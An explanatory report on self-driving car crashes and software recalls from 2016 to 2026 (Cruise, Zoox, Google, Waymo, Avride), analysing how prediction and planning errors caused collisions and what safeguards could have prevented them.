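On May 8, 2025, also in San Francisco, an electric scooter rider ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi and fell right next to it. The robotaxi then started to move but did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which covers 270 vehicles, states that below 0.5 meters per second (about 1 mph), the vehicle "may not detect the presence of a prone VRU" (vulnerable road user) at certain places immediately beside it. It could therefore drive off from a stop after losing track of a person lying next to it. By May 21, Zoox had installed a software update to fix this on all the affected vehicles in use on public roads. The filing doesn't describe what the update changed.

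Zoox's defect resembles Cruise's because both systems lost track of a person who was low and close to the car, and both cars then moved. But Cruise's car had run the person over and misjudged where the impact was, while Zoox's was stopped when someone hit it.

Zoox had the kind of safeguard that Cruise's crash showed was needed. According to the filing, a separate system detected impacts and alerted remote staff to take a closer look. Zoox cited it as one reason why the defect posed no risk at higher speeds. The vehicle still moved after the scooter's impact on May 8. It is unclear from the filing whether the system registered that impact, or whether an alert would have kept the vehicle from moving while staff looked.

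The affected Zoox software dates from August 2024 onward, nine months or more after Cruise publicly described the danger to a pedestrian low on the ground in its recall. A natural test after that recall would have been to lay a dummy at many positions around a stopped vehicle and see whether the vehicle drove off. This would probably have exposed the gap, although Zoox called the circumstances rare, so a few trials could have missed them.

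Zoox handled the aftermath very differently from Cruise. It stopped all driverless operations to investigate, reported the incident to NHTSA the next day and filed the recall within two weeks. The near miss suggests that Cruise's experience had changed how Zoox responded to such an event more than it had changed Zoox's software. It can't show what the rest of the industry had learned, because a competitor that had fixed the problem would have had no incident to report.

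### Could Cruise have provided for this?

Rescue services had been freeing people from under vehicles for as long as there had been cars. In 2011, a widely seen video showed bystanders in Logan, Utah, lifting a burning car off a trapped motorcyclist. Since 2018, US rules have required backup cameras in new cars, largely because drivers kept backing over people, often small children, who were too low and close to see. These examples show that the hazard was known, though not how often cars trap people.

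Cruise's software already had the right response to a frontal collision with a vulnerable road user, which was to stop and stay put, but the subsystem failed to select it. The bizarre way the woman reached the road doesn't excuse the failure, because a pedestrian who had tripped in front of the car could have ended up in the same position, low and hidden from the lidar.

The software needed only to represent that the car had hit someone whose position was unknown. It did not need to model how a trapped person moves. Under ISO 21448, the lidar's blind area is a performance insufficiency, while allowing the car to drive off when the person's position is uncertain is an insufficiency of specification. The second was much easier to correct because it did not require better sensors.

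The car had detected the collision before it first stopped, so it had enough information to stay stopped, though not enough to locate the woman. Waiting would have given remote staff time to connect. Exponent had excused the car's late braking by comparing it with a human driver, but it wrote that an alert driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

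### The price of waiting

A general rule against moving after a collision might cause too much disruption. Koopman proposes two versions. Under the milder one, the car waits briefly for remote assistance. Under the stricter one, it does not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be underneath.

The milder version would take a minute or so per collision and would probably have been enough in San Francisco. The stricter version can take longer because a car's exterior cameras may not show what is under it, so someone may have to come and look. Cruise's support staff took 10 to 15 minutes to reach the scene on October 2.

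NHTSA lists 34 crashes among the 2,759 reports that Cruise identified for its investigation. Blocking a lane for 15 minutes after each crash would have added up to eight and a half hours. There may have been more stops than that, because the list may not include every crash and the collision detector may have reacted to potholes or slammed doors. But even ten times as many stops would come to 85 hours, spread over the whole fleet's driving. The jams that had angered San Francisco were mostly caused by cars stranded for other reasons, so a rule that applied only after a collision would have added little to them.

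Waiting can also be dangerous. Another vehicle may hit a car stopped on a fast road, and it may be right for a car on a railroad crossing or beside a fire to move at once. Those situations call for exceptions, which remote staff could approve after checking the cameras. Cruise's car stopped on an ordinary city street with a 25 mph limit, where no exception was needed. The evidence suggests that the answer to all four questions is yes, with more certainty than for anything the car might have done before it hit the pedestrian.

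The rule would work only if the car detected the contact. Someone who faints beside a parked robotaxi, or falls off a scooter without touching the car, would not set off a collision detector. To protect them, the car would need to confirm that nobody is lying next to it before it moves off each time, a check that Zoox's vehicle lacked.

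## What went wrong when automated cars misjudged other vehicles?

In five cases between 2016 and 2025, automated cars from Google, Cruise, Waymo and Zoox collided with other vehicles after predicting their movements wrongly. Nobody died, and only one case involved injuries. The cars made these errors even though vehicles should be easier to predict than pedestrians. Vehicles usually keep to a lane, they can't turn on the spot, and their position on the road often shows where they are going.

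The companies wrote most of the public record. Four of the cases led to recall reports, but in three of those reports the company left the cause field blank. Most of what is known about the mechanisms therefore comes from the companies' defect descriptions and blog posts.

### Google, February 2016: the bus that did not yield

On February 14, 2016, a test car from Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo later that year, was preparing to turn right from El Camino Real in Mountain View, California. The right lane was wide enough for two lines of traffic, and the car had moved over to the curb. Sandbags near a storm drain blocked its way, so it stopped and let some vehicles pass. As it angled back toward the center of the lane at about 2 mph, it hit the side of a bus passing at 15 mph. According to Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), the software had detected the bus but predicted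 that it would yield "because we were ahead of it."

The prediction was plausible, and Google's test driver, who was watching the bus in the mirror, also expected it to slow down or stop. The car and bus collided about three seconds later, according to the accident report quoted by Live Science. At a steady 15 mph, the bus would have covered 20 meters in that time, and gentle braking at 2 m/s² would have stopped it within 11 meters. The bus driver could therefore have yielded, but had little reason to, since the lane had room for both vehicles and the car had been standing still.

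The car's failure to abandon its prediction that the bus would yield is harder to defend. A bus that is going to yield slows down, and this one was still traveling at about 15 mph when the car hit it. One second before the collision, the bus would have had to brake at more than 3 m/s² to stop behind the car, which is harsh for a bus that may have standing passengers. By the time they collided, the front of the bus was already level with the car. The car was moving at 2 mph and could have stopped within 10 centimeters once its brakes engaged.

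Google's engineers replayed the incident and thousands of variations in simulation, and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to yield. This makes the initial prediction more cautious, but the car would also need to keep checking whether the bus was slowing down. Google didn't mention such a check in its account.

Google had begun programming its cars to keep to the right side of wide lanes only a few weeks earlier. This helped the traffic behind them, but the cars then had to merge back into the middle of the lane, which required a prediction about that traffic that they had rarely needed when they waited in the middle.

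Drivers know that buses often don't give way, and software can assign a different chance of yielding to each type of vehicle. The car had detected the bus, and waiting for it to pass would have taken a few seconds. The car only had to stop again when the bus didn't slow down, rather than wait for every approaching vehicle, which might have kept it at the curb indefinitely in heavy traffic.

### Cruise, June 2022: straight ahead from the right-turn lane

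At 11 p.m. on June 3, 2022, the day after Cruise received permission to charge fares, one of its driverless cars was traveling east on Geary Boulevard in San Francisco. It began an unprotected left turn (a turn across oncoming traffic without a green arrow). A Toyota Prius was approaching from the opposite direction at about 40 mph, in a bus and right-turn lane with a 25 mph speed limit.

According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right onto the same street as the Cruise car, directly into the car's path. A safety feature called the reflexive planner braked hard to avoid a front-end collision. The Prius then left the turn lane, drove straight through the intersection and hit the right rear of the Cruise car. Occupants of both vehicles were treated for minor injuries, according to IoT World Today's *Self-Driving Car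 Crash Under Review*.

The speed of the Prius was evidence against a right turn, although the software had a sensible reason to expect one. Following a curve of radius *r* at speed *v* requires a sideways acceleration of *v*² / *r*. If the path around the corner has a radius of 10 meters, turning at 40 mph (17.9 meters per second) would require 32 m/s², more than three times what tires can provide. A driver who keeps the sideways acceleration to a tolerable 3 m/s² must take the corner at about 12 mph. Slowing to that speed from 40 mph takes 36 meters of firm braking at 4 m/s².

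A right turn therefore became less likely with every meter the Prius traveled without slowing. Cruise's filing doesn't include the distance between the cars at the time of the prediction or whether the Prius had braked, so it's unclear how early this evidence was available. The error resembles one in Tempe, where Uber's software expected a bicycle to travel along its lane although a person was pushing it across. In both cases, the software gave the road user's lane too much weight compared with its observed movement.

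Cruise defended the braking, writing that the car had to choose between two risks and chose the one less likely to cause a serious collision. A speeding driver might take the turn too fast and swing wide, but a car that brakes in the middle of an intersection blocks the path of anyone who goes straight. It would have been safer for the Cruise car to wait before turning until the Prius had passed, whichever way it went.

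NHTSA described the defect less favorably than Cruise did. Claims Journal's *GM’s Cruise Recalls 80 Self-Driving Cars Due to Risk of Crash* (2022) quotes the agency as saying the software could "incorrectly predict another vehicle's path or be insufficiently reactive" to a sudden change of path. Cruise wrote in an attachment to its filing that NHTSA had suggested a recall report as the proper way to inform the public, and that the company agreed to file one in deference to the agency. Cruise also cited the police finding that the other driver was most at fault.

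After the crash, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and reduced the area where they drove. On July 6 it released new software, then gradually allowed the turns again. The recall covered 80 driving systems. According to Cruise, the new version would have chosen a different path and avoided the collision, but the filing doesn't explain what changed in the predictions.

Cruise noted that this was the only such incident in more than 123,560 driverless unprotected left turns. With only one event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 22,000 turns to one in 5 million. At the observed rate, a fleet of 1,000 cars each making 20 such turns a day would have a similar incident about every six days.

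Drivers commonly speed and go straight from turn lanes, so the behavior was known, and a model could easily represent both turning and going straight. The Cruise car could probably have detected the other car's excessive speed in time, but not its sudden move out of the turn lane. Waiting for the speeding car would have taken a few seconds and probably prevented the crash, unless the Cruise car was already committed to its turn when the other car's speed became clear.

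### Cruise, March 2023: the hidden front of a bus

Tracking software often represents a vehicle as a rigid box with one position and one direction. This fails for an articulated bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. When the bus pulls out from a stop, the front section may point along the lane while the rear is still angled toward the curb. A single box can't match both, so the software may misjudge the bus's direction and length. The usual solution is to model the bus as two boxes connected by a joint.

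Cruise's software accounted for the way articulated buses bend, and this contributed to its misjudgment of one in San Francisco. On March 23, 2023, a city bus pulled out from a stop in front of a driverless Cruise car, which initially detected both sections of the bus. As the bus moved into the lane, its rear section completely blocked the car's view of the front section. The bus then slowed down. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it.

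The car therefore reacted to the predicted movement of a section of the bus it couldn't see, although the section directly ahead was slowing. It braked too late and hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. The crash slightly damaged the car's front fender and injured no one.

Such a prediction goes wrong within seconds. Suppose the bus is moving at 6 meters per second when its front disappears from view, and it then brakes at 1.5 m/s². Two seconds later, both sections have moved 9 meters. If the software assumes the front has kept its speed, it places the front 12 meters from where it disappeared, which is 3 meters farther from the rear than the joint allows. After four seconds, the bus has stopped and the error has grown to 12 meters.

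Because the joint can't stretch, slowing at the rear is strong evidence that the front is slowing too. The software predicted the rear's motion from the front's, but apparently did not use the visible rear to correct its estimate of the front. An ordinary rule for keeping a safe distance from whatever is directly ahead would have prevented the collision.

In this crash, Cruise's software kept tracking the front of the bus after the sensors could no longer detect it, but relied too heavily on the prediction that the bus was still moving. This also complicates the remedy for a pedestrian who disappears from the sensors' view next to a car. Software should keep a hidden object in its model but increase its uncertainty about the object's position and motion.

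The part of the software responsible was released on January 12, ten weeks before the crash. Cruise installed a new version on all its cars within two days of the collision, and its recall covered 300 driving systems. In Cruise's simulations, such collisions were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions, because the error depended on the positions of both vehicles, the car's speed and the bus braking within a few seconds of its front becoming hidden.

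Here the answer to all four questions is clearly yes. Cruise itself called the bus's behavior "reasonable and predictable." The software could represent a slowing bus, the rear section was in plain view, and keeping a safe distance from the bus would have had almost no drawbacks. A braking bus is not hard to foresee, although Cruise's simulations may explain why engineers missed the error beforehand.

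### Waymo, December 2023: the pickup on tow

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backward. The tow truck was driving straight ahead in the center turn lane, and the pickup trailed at an angle, partly in the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane, and its front left touched the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car was carrying passengers, and nobody was hurt.

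Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) traces the problem to the towed pickup's front wheels. When a tow truck lifts a pickup's rear wheels and pulls it backward, the front wheels, which steer, stay on the road. If they point to one side, the pickup doesn't line up behind the truck.

The equation for a trailer shows why this is unusual. Let *v* be the tow truck's speed, *L* the distance from the coupling to the wheels on the road, and *φ* the angle between the towed vehicle and a truck driving straight ahead. If the towed vehicle's wheels aren't turned, then:

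rate of change of *φ* = −(*v* / *L*) · sin *φ*

Suppose the truck is traveling at 12 meters per second (27 mph), *L* is 4 meters and the angle starts at 15 degrees. The angle shrinks to less than 1 degree within a second, bringing the pickup almost into line with the truck. But if the pickup's wheels are turned by 15 degrees, it settles at that angle, with its far end about a meter to one side.

Software would have wrongly predicted that the pickup was about to leave the Waymo car's lane if it expected the pickup to swing into line. It would have made much the same mistake if it assumed that a vehicle moves only forward or backward along the direction its body points. At 12 meters per second, a pickup moving along its own axis at 15 degrees to the road would drift sideways at about 3 meters per second and cross most of a lane in one second.

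Waymo has not published the assumption its software made. In *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the company blamed the incorrect prediction on a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup. That description fits both explanations and suggests that the software gave the pickup's orientation too much weight.

The pickup apparently traveled roughly parallel to the lane, so extending its measured velocity would probably have predicted its path well. Software still needs to consider orientation, because when a car starts to turn, its body rotates before it has moved far sideways, which makes orientation an early sign of a turn. A model could use orientation at first and give it less weight if the vehicle repeatedly failed to move in the direction it pointed.

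The second collision shows that the first was not an isolated sensor fault. Cars running the same software tend to make the same mistake, whereas two human drivers might have judged the pickup differently. Waymo could perhaps have warned its other cars after the first collision, though it had only minutes to understand what had happened.

Waymo installed new software from December 20 to January 12. NHTSA (2024) counted 444 affected driving systems. Waymo said the chance of meeting vehicles in this configuration was exceptionally low.

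Few designers would have foreseen a pickup being towed backward, with its wheels turned, in a lane where the truck shouldn't have been. The broader category of objects that don't move in the direction they point was much easier to foresee, since it includes skidding cars and swaying trailers. Software could represent such objects using measured velocity. The pickup stayed at an angle, so the data probably showed the mismatch between its orientation and its motion in time, and slowing behind it would have caused little inconvenience. There is some doubt about how much a general change to handle such objects would have worsened predictions of ordinary turns.

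### Zoox, April 2025: the car in the driveway

On April 8, 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas was approaching a driveway as a passenger car pulled out. The robotaxi predicted that the car would continue into its lane, so it slowed and steered right, apparently to pass behind the car. But the car stopped to let the robotaxi pass, and the two collided. No one was injured.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the defect as an "inaccurately confident prediction" that a car creeping out of a driveway will continue, when it actually stops. Carrier Management quoted the company's similar description of a vehicle that "slowly approaches perpendicularly and stops." A driver who edges forward is often checking for a gap, so a slow approach is weak evidence that the car will enter the road.

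Zoox concluded from simulations and analysis that the problem would occur only above 40 mph. A faster car has less time to correct a mistake. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 13 meters to stop from 30 mph and 29 meters from 45 mph. If a robotaxi is 20 meters from the other car when it detects that the car has stopped, it can still brake in time at 30 mph but not at 45 mph.

Zoox paused all driverless operations after the crash. Two days later, it resumed them in areas where its vehicles would stay below 40 mph, and by April 17 it had installed new software on all 270 affected vehicles in use on public roads. The company has not published what it changed. Its recall the following month, which involved a fallen scooter rider, concerned a different defect.

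### When the less likely path is the dangerous one

A planner can make a poor choice even if the forecast is accurate. Suppose a robotaxi predicts a 95 percent chance that a car in a driveway will pull out and a 5 percent chance that it will stop. The robotaxi can steer behind the car's expected path or brake in its own lane, where it still has room to stop. Assign a cost of 1,000 to a collision and 5 to the braking, which includes the discomfort, the delay and the small risk that someone hits the robotaxi from behind:

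| Action | Cost if the car pulls out (95%) | Cost if the car stops (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer behind it | 0 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Brake in the lane | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The expected cost is the sum of each possible cost multiplied by its probability. For steering, this is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. A planner that weighed both paths would brake, but one that considered only the most probable path would steer, because steering has zero cost if the car pulls out. With these costs, steering is better only if the chance that the car will stop is below 0.5 percent.

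If the true chance of stopping is still 5 percent but the software estimates it at 0.1 percent, the planner calculates an expected cost of 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 for steering, compared with 5 for braking. It therefore steers, even though it considered both paths. Zoox's phrase "inaccurately confident" suggests this second kind of error, though the filing doesn't include the probabilities or describe how the planner used them.

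Engineers can check for overconfidence by comparing forecasts with outcomes, which is known as testing a model's calibration. If a model forecasts a 0.1 percent chance that a car emerging from a driveway in this way will stop, about one in 1,000 such cars should stop. If the true figure is 5 percent, about 50 will, so even a modest set of recordings would expose the error. But the engineers have to examine this situation separately, because if they averaged the results over all vehicles on all roads, accurate forecasts for cars that follow their lanes could hide the mistake.

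A car can also delay its choice. At 45 mph, a robotaxi 60 meters from the driveway can continue for one second and still have 40 meters left. It would then need about 10 meters for a half-second reaction and 29 meters to brake, so it has just enough room to wait. If it eases off during that second, it will have more room to stop. A planner that compares only complete paths may miss this option, because easing off is most useful when the car can change its plan a second later.

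By this reasoning, the answer to all four questions is also yes in the Zoox case. Drivers pull partway out of driveways and stop every day, and a model can represent both continuing and stopping. The robotaxi had detected the car and could have prepared for either outcome before it steered. Slowing gently for a car that was already entering the roadway would rarely have caused much trouble, although braking hard for every car in a driveway would be unacceptable on a fast road.

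Braking doesn't always minimize expected harm. In Cruise's left-turn crash, suppose that a front-end collision had a harm score of 1,000 and a collision with the side of the car had a score of 600. Suppose also that braking would have led to the side collision if the Prius went straight, and that continuing would have led to the front-end collision if it turned. If *p* is the probability of a turn, the expected harm is 1,000 × *p* for continuing and 600 × (1 − *p*) for braking, so braking is better only if the turn is more than 37.5 percent likely. A planner that braked whenever a severe collision was possible would sometimes stop in the path of another vehicle.

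### Ordinary behavior and an unusual object

Only the pickup in Phoenix was a truly unusual object. The other four cases involved ordinary behavior: a bus that kept going, a driver who misused a turn lane, a bus that stopped, and a car that edged out of a driveway. Articulated buses have an unusual shape, but Cruise acknowledged that its cars encountered them every day in San Francisco.

The companies nevertheless stressed that the crashes were rare. Cruise called the Prius crash a "singular, exceptional event" and attributed the bus crash to a unique combination of positions, speeds and timing. Each full sequence of events may have been that unusual, but this is a better excuse for missing a software error than for failing to plan for the other vehicle's behavior.

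In several cases, the car was also measuring movement that didn't fit its forecast. The bus in the Google crash was not slowing, the rear of the bus in the Cruise crash was slowing, and the pickup in Phoenix was not moving in the direction it pointed. A car could routinely compare its forecast from a second ago with what has happened since. If the two differ by more than measurement error can explain, the car could give the forecast less weight and leave more room.

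In the invented example of the braking bus, the forecast would be off by 0.75 meters after one second and 3 meters after two. A threshold of half a meter would catch the error quickly, but many harmless changes in speed would also exceed it, so the car's first response would have to be mild. The check would have been less useful in Las Vegas, because a car that creeps forward looks like one about to pull out until it stops. The robotaxi could have detected its mistake only when it had little time left.

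### Recalls in 2026

Self-driving cars developed by Avride may have made similar errors. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Avride cars that had changed lanes into other vehicles or failed to avoid vehicles and objects in the road. The agency's opening document lists 16 crashes, one of which caused an injury. Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) refers to 21 incidents that the company reported between December 2025 and April 2026.

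Avride recalled 223 driving systems in August. According to NHTSA (2026), the software could make a car change lanes, merge or veer "without yielding or maintaining a safe distance from other vehicles." This description of the car's actions is not enough to attribute the crashes to wrong predictions. The software might have missed the other vehicle, wrongly predicted that it would slow down, or predicted its path correctly and accepted too small a gap.

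Other recalls in 2026 concerned road hazards, not wrong predictions of another vehicle's path. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that might slow but not stop for a flooded lane, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that might drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers a failure to detect and respond to heavy smoke.

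Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a fault that led to a recall in December 2025. A car yielding to a school bus could determine that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, then drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to the filing, the car misjudged what the situation required rather than where the bus would go. Moving out of the way helps a city bus that is trying to leave a stop, but a school bus with its stop arm out is stopped for children, who may be crossing where the car can't detect them.

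## What about people the car cannot see, or who react to what it does?

Path prediction starts from a detected object, so it can't predict the path of a child who is still hidden behind a parked car. It is also inadequate if it assumes that other people's movements don't depend on the car's. A motorcyclist following closely may be in danger only if the car brakes, and children crossing in front of a school bus rely on a car that has stopped for them to stay stopped.

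### Santa Monica, January 2026: the girl behind the SUV

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who was running across a street in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned left at the corner. The girl had minor injuries.

According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle on the side facing away from the Waymo car, then ran out between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Suburban was between her and the approaching Waymo car. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) describes the Suburban as double-parked, but the NTSB's later account, which draws on video, describes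 it as waiting in traffic.

The car was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet (12 meters) past the end of a 15 mph school zone. A car leaving the school zone at 15 mph and accelerating gently at 1 m/s² would reach 17 mph within about 6 meters, so a speed of 17 mph doesn't show that the car was speeding in the school zone.

Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 mph before contact. The NTSB's account confirms the initial speed but doesn't include the impact speed. It was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records cited in KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

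After the impact, the car stopped almost immediately and stayed in place, as Cruise's car should have done in 2023. It moved to the curb only after a remote assistance agent had called 911 and then directed it there.

### Planning for someone who may be there

A planner can allow for hidden people by assuming they exist. It can work out which parts of the street the car's sensors can't reach, such as the area behind a large vehicle. At the edge of each hidden area, it can place an imaginary person, give that person a plausible speed, and calculate whether the car could respond in time if they came out at the worst moment. If it couldn't, the car slows down or moves over before anyone appears.

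Suppose a car is passing a line of stopped SUVs, leaving 2 meters of room, and a child might run out between two of them at 2.5 meters per second. The car's roof sensor is 3 meters to the side of the line. When the car is 10 meters from the gap, the nearer SUV blocks the sensor's view of a child half a meter beyond its corner until she is 15 centimeters from leaving the line. She will be in the car's path about 0.8 seconds later.

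To be sure of not driving into her, the car must have stopped by then. If it takes 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s², its highest safe speed is 7 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 3.5 meters per second, or about 8 mph. The result depends heavily on how much room the car leaves:

| Room beside the SUVs | Time until the child is in the car's path | Highest speed that avoids any impact | Highest speed if the impact must not exceed 5 mph |
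|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.4 s | 2 mph | 7 mph |
| 2 m | 0.8 s | 8 mph | 13 mph |
| 3 m | 1.2 s | 14 mph | 19 mph |

Each extra meter of room allows the car to drive about 6 mph faster, so on a wide street moving over can help as much as slowing down. On a narrow street, a car that always assumed a hidden child could run out would pass every parked vehicle at walking pace. Designers therefore have to decide when a hidden child is likely enough for the car to allow for one. They can take place and time into account, because a child is much more likely to run out near a school at drop-off time than on the same street at midnight.

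Waymo has not published what its planner assumed about the spaces between the waiting vehicles that morning.

### An attentive driver, also at 17 mph

Waymo said that, according to its "peer-reviewed model," a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Its statement doesn't name the model, but Waymo has published one called NIEON, named for a "non-impaired" driver who always has "eyes on" the danger. The model estimates how long this driver would take to realize that events were not going as expected, then simulates an evasive maneuver such as braking.

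The two impact speeds imply a difference in reaction time. If both the car and the human braked at 7 m/s², the car must have braked over the last 3.6 meters and the human would have braked over the last 1.3 meters. A car going 17 mph covers the 2.3-meter difference in 0.3 seconds. Waymo's claim therefore implies that its car started braking about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive human would have, which is quite believable.

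However, the comparison seems to assume the human was driving as fast as the car when the girl appeared. A careful driver who had just seen the school might have been going more slowly, and Waymo's figure doesn't account for that. NHTSA opened its investigation partly to determine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near an elementary school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians around.

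At 15 mph, the limit in the zone it had just left, the Waymo car would probably have stopped just short of the girl. It slowed from 17 to 6 mph before hitting her, and if its braking was steady, it could have stopped completely in the same distance from √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph. If the attentive human driver in Waymo's comparison needed one second to react, that driver could have stopped in time from a little under 14 mph, despite reacting more slowly than the Waymo car.

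These estimates rely on Waymo's impact speed and assume that the girl would have appeared when the car was in the same place. But the point of contact also suggests that the car could have avoided her with a little more time. She came from the car's left and it hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost crossed in front of it.

Waymo can reply that 17 mph was well under the limit and that many human drivers would have gone faster. That would be a fair defense if the car were compared with average drivers, but regulators usually use a competent and careful driver as the benchmark. Near a school, such a driver's main advantage over an average one may be the speed they choose before a hazard appears.

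The danger was known. School zones and crossing guards exist largely because children run into the street. A planner could represent this danger with an imaginary child. The car's sensors could not detect the girl in time, but there was plenty of evidence that a child might be there: the school, the time of day, other children, a crossing guard and a line of vehicles that blocked the view. Driving 100 meters at 12 mph instead of 17 mph would have taken five or six seconds longer.

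There is therefore a good case that the car should have been going more slowly. It is less clear that a gap in its behavior model explains its speed, because the software may have allowed for hidden children and rated the remaining risk as acceptable. The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause.

### Zoox, April 2024: the motorcyclists behind

In March 2025, Zoox recalled the software in 258 vehicles after motorcyclists had run into two of them. Zoox described both collisions in a chronology filed with the recall. On April 24, 2024, in Las Vegas, a Zoox vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it as a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake the vehicle. Four days later, in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lines of traffic quickly came up behind another Zoox vehicle and moved across from left to right. The software wrongly predicted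 a collision and braked hard, and the motorcyclist hit the vehicle.

The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) explains that both vehicles involved were retrofitted test vehicles with safety drivers, not Zoox's purpose-built robotaxis, which have no steering wheel, although some of the robotaxis had similar software. The one in San Francisco was a Toyota Highlander traveling at 7 mph just after a light had turned green, according to a copy of the crash report in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*.

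The recall covered two faults. The first, as summarized by Reuters (Shepardson and Sophia, 2025), was overcautious braking when the vehicle's light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. The second was braking for a motorcyclist or cyclist approaching rapidly from behind.

After analyzing Zoox's data on hard braking, NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) that the company's vehicles had contributed to four collisions, more than Zoox's chronology mentions. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. Zoox said that neither fault had recurred after April 28, 2024, so the two collisions missing from its chronology may have been earlier or of a different kind.

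Zoox argued that neither fault was a safety defect, because the situations were unlikely and the collisions were not severe. It filed the recall "in light of NHTSA's position." By then it had updated the software on all the vehicles, and NHTSA accepted its data as showing that the update had fixed the problem.

### What braking does to the person behind

NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024), sent to Zoox, noted that in both collisions the vehicle had braked for a road user whose front end was not ahead of its own. The agency wrote that sudden braking is particularly dangerous for people following because they can't reasonably anticipate it. A driver who sees a child run out expects the car ahead to stop, but has no reason to expect it when the road looks clear.

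Suppose a car is moving at 7 mph (3.1 meters per second), as in San Francisco, and a motorcyclist is 10 meters behind at 18 mph (8 meters per second). The motorcyclist takes one second to react. If the car keeps its speed, the motorcyclist then needs to brake at only 2.4 m/s² to avoid it. If the car instead brakes at 5 m/s², it stops after one meter, and the motorcyclist has only 3 meters left after reacting. Stopping within that distance requires braking at 10.8 m/s², more than most motorcycles can manage.

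The risk to people behind the car affects how sure it should be of a hazard before it brakes hard. With the penalties from the Zoox driveway example, 1,000 for a collision and 5 for braking, hard braking is worthwhile if the chance that the hazard is real exceeds 0.5 percent. If a motorcyclist close behind raises the braking penalty to 200, the threshold rises to 20 percent. A planner that still uses a penalty of 5 with the motorcyclist there will brake too readily.

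If a child is almost certainly in the road, the car should brake hard no matter who is behind it. A motorcyclist following the car changes the decision only when the hazard is doubtful. Even then, the car can often brake gently first, which turns on its brake lights and gives the motorcyclist time to respond.

In San Francisco, the motorcyclist was both the hazard and the person following the car. The software may have expected the motorcyclist to cut in front of the car, in which case braking would make sense. But if the motorcyclist is still behind, braking makes a collision more likely. The software needed separate forecasts of what the motorcyclist would do if the car braked and if it kept going. NHTSA asked Zoox for the predicted paths that had influenced each decision to brake, and for the software's confidence in them, but the recall documents don't include Zoox's answers.

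Motorcyclists commonly overtake, and lane splitting is legal in California, so both behaviors were known and software could represent them. In San Francisco, the software braked in response to the motorcyclist, so it had detected the motorcycle, and it would have been better not to brake hard. The Las Vegas case is less certain, because Zoox did not say whether the software was tracking the motorcyclist, and a cyclist near a crosswalk when the light changes may well ride into the road. A slower start or gentle braking would have left room for the cyclist with much less risk to the motorcyclist.

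### Waymo, 2025: driving on past a school bus

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. These were traffic violations, and Waymo reported no collisions related to the fault.

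Some of the violations were still alarming. In Atlanta on September 22, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus, then drove around its front and along its other side. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that the car passed near students who were getting off. In NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025), a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, describes a car that drove past a bus "only moments after a student crossed in front of the vehicle," while the student was still in the road.

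A car that stops and then drives on may be more dangerous than one that never stops. Children watch for cars that keep moving, but a stopped car seems to be waiting for them. Waymo stressed in its recall report that the car's ability to detect and avoid people remained fully functional. That ability offers some protection, but a bus can hide a child from the car, as the Suburban did in Santa Monica.

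### How one bus rule overrode another

Waymo had designed its cars to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. For example, a car blocking a city bus that is trying to leave a stop should move. These features had existed for some time without causing trouble at school buses. According to Waymo, the trouble began with a software release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September.

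The company has not published the exact logic, but its description suggests this sequence:

1. A school bus stops and puts out its stop arm, and the Waymo car stops for it.
2. The software predicts that the bus, or another priority vehicle, intends to move.
3. Because the car is in the way, the software determines that it is impeding that vehicle.
4. The software ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped, so the car drives on.

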